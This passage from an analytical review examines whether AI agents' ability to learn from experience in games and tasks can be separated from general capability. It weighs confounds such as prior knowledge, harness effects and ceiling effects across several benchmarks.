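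The equation assumes that a harness helps every model by the same amount on this scale, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that this would fail for learning. Replacing raw history with EvoTest reduced Kimi K3's gain by 15.1 points but slightly increased GPT-5 Mini's. Mean scores don't fit the assumption either. Compared with the simple harness without memory, OpenCode raised the mean scores of Kimi K3 and Opus 5 by 18.3 and 17.2 points but lowered GPT-5 Mini's by 8.2. A single number for OpenCode can't represent both the increases and the decrease. The equation would need another term for how well each model suits each harness, and Kimi K3's learning ability would then be defined only for a particular harness.

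### Four other reasons for a rising score

To test whether learning is separate from capability, researchers must first establish that a rising score reflects learning. The score could instead rise because the model already had the relevant knowledge, made extra attempts, used a better harness, or started with a low score that left plenty of room to improve. The studies differ in how well they guard against these alternatives.

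| Benchmark | Prior knowledge | Extra attempts | Harness | Room to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATArena | Partly, through variants with altered rules | No agent rewrites its program without feedback | Same for the six minimal agents | Partly, because opponents improve |
| SAGE | Familiar or adapted games | Matched budget | Context limits differ between models | Not controlled |
| Learn2Play Bench | New games with hidden rules | No-memory control for three backbones, outside OpenCode | Same for the eleven backbones | Not controlled |
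| *S³Gym* | Well-known types of game, with rules explained | Separate tests, but no group without a record | Same for the seven main models | Not controlled |
| *EvaLearn* | New problems of familiar types | One attempt per problem, also solved alone | Same prompt, no tools | Not controlled |
| *PAST-Bench* | Private facts that no model could know | Same episode with and without saved experience | Same for the seven models | Similar starting scores, though not by design |

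No study controls for all four by design. *PAST-Bench* comes closest, but its best-controlled tasks test only whether an assistant can retain and retrieve a fact. Its procedural tasks require more, but prior knowledge could again affect the results because a model may already know a technical routine.

The games that best control for prior knowledge do not control for ceiling effects. In Plague, Opus 5.5's first scores left it little room to improve, however good a learner it was. A designer could fix this by giving each backbone a version of the game hard enough to bring its first scores down to a common level. But a 20-point gain on a hard version may not be equivalent to a 20-point gain on an easy one.

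To address prior knowledge, Fu and colleagues rely on their altered rules. The slopes still differ between agents under those rules, and they take this as confirmation that CATArena measures an intrinsic ability, independent of familiarity with the task. This is a weak test, because the slopes would differ between agents even if they were random. A better test is whether the same agents learned well under both the standard and the altered rules, which the spread of the slopes doesn't show.

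Prior knowledge and general capability are also easy to confuse. Inventing a game removes the advantage of anything a model may have read about that game, such as openings or walkthroughs, but the model still has general knowledge of how to investigate, such as changing one factor at a time. Kimi K3 did this in Poisoner, and GPT-5 Mini did not. One could call the difference learning ability or scientific common sense acquired in training, and no choice of game will settle which description is right.

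### Concept, measurement and fact

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "separate", which has at least three meanings here. Learning and performance are separate in concept, because learning is a change in the level of performance.

Researchers can also measure learning separately from task success if they have enough repeated runs and a no-memory control. Several of the studies have either the repeated runs or the control, and their gains are often too large to be due to chance.

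Learning and task success can be different quantities, measured in different ways, and still both depend on general capability, just as a car's top speed and acceleration both depend on its engine. To show that learning is separate from general capability, researchers need cases where one changes and the other doesn't.

Changing the harness doesn't cleanly separate learning from task success, because the companies' own harnesses helped at the start of a series as well as later on. When Li and colleagues moved Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code, its gain rose, but so did its estimated opening level, from about 43 to 49 points. Moving GPT-5.6-SOL to Codex also raised both, with the opening level rising by about 10 points.

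Wiping the memory partly separates learning from task success, because it removed nearly all of Kimi K3's gain but could not have affected its first episode, which has no earlier record to lose. This shows only that learning needs a memory, not that the skill of using the memory is different from the reasoning a model applies to any other text.

The comparison between o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 is more promising, because both are strong reasoning models and they scored almost the same without feedback. General capability, at least as the unaided score measures it, can't explain a difference of nearly 20 points in how experience affected their scores. But fixed examples also hurt DeepSeek-R1, so it may simply handle long prompts badly. That would matter to anyone building an agent, but few people would call it a difference in the ability to learn.

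A more direct experiment would train a model to use records of its own play, then test it on games it had never practised. If its gains rose in most of those games while its scores without memory and its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed the same, that would be good evidence for a separate and fairly general learning ability. If the gains rose only in games like those used in training, the third view would be more plausible. If all three measures rose together, the second view would be more plausible. The published tables best fit a mixture of the second and third views, because stronger models gain more on average, but which of them gains most in a given game is close to unpredictable.
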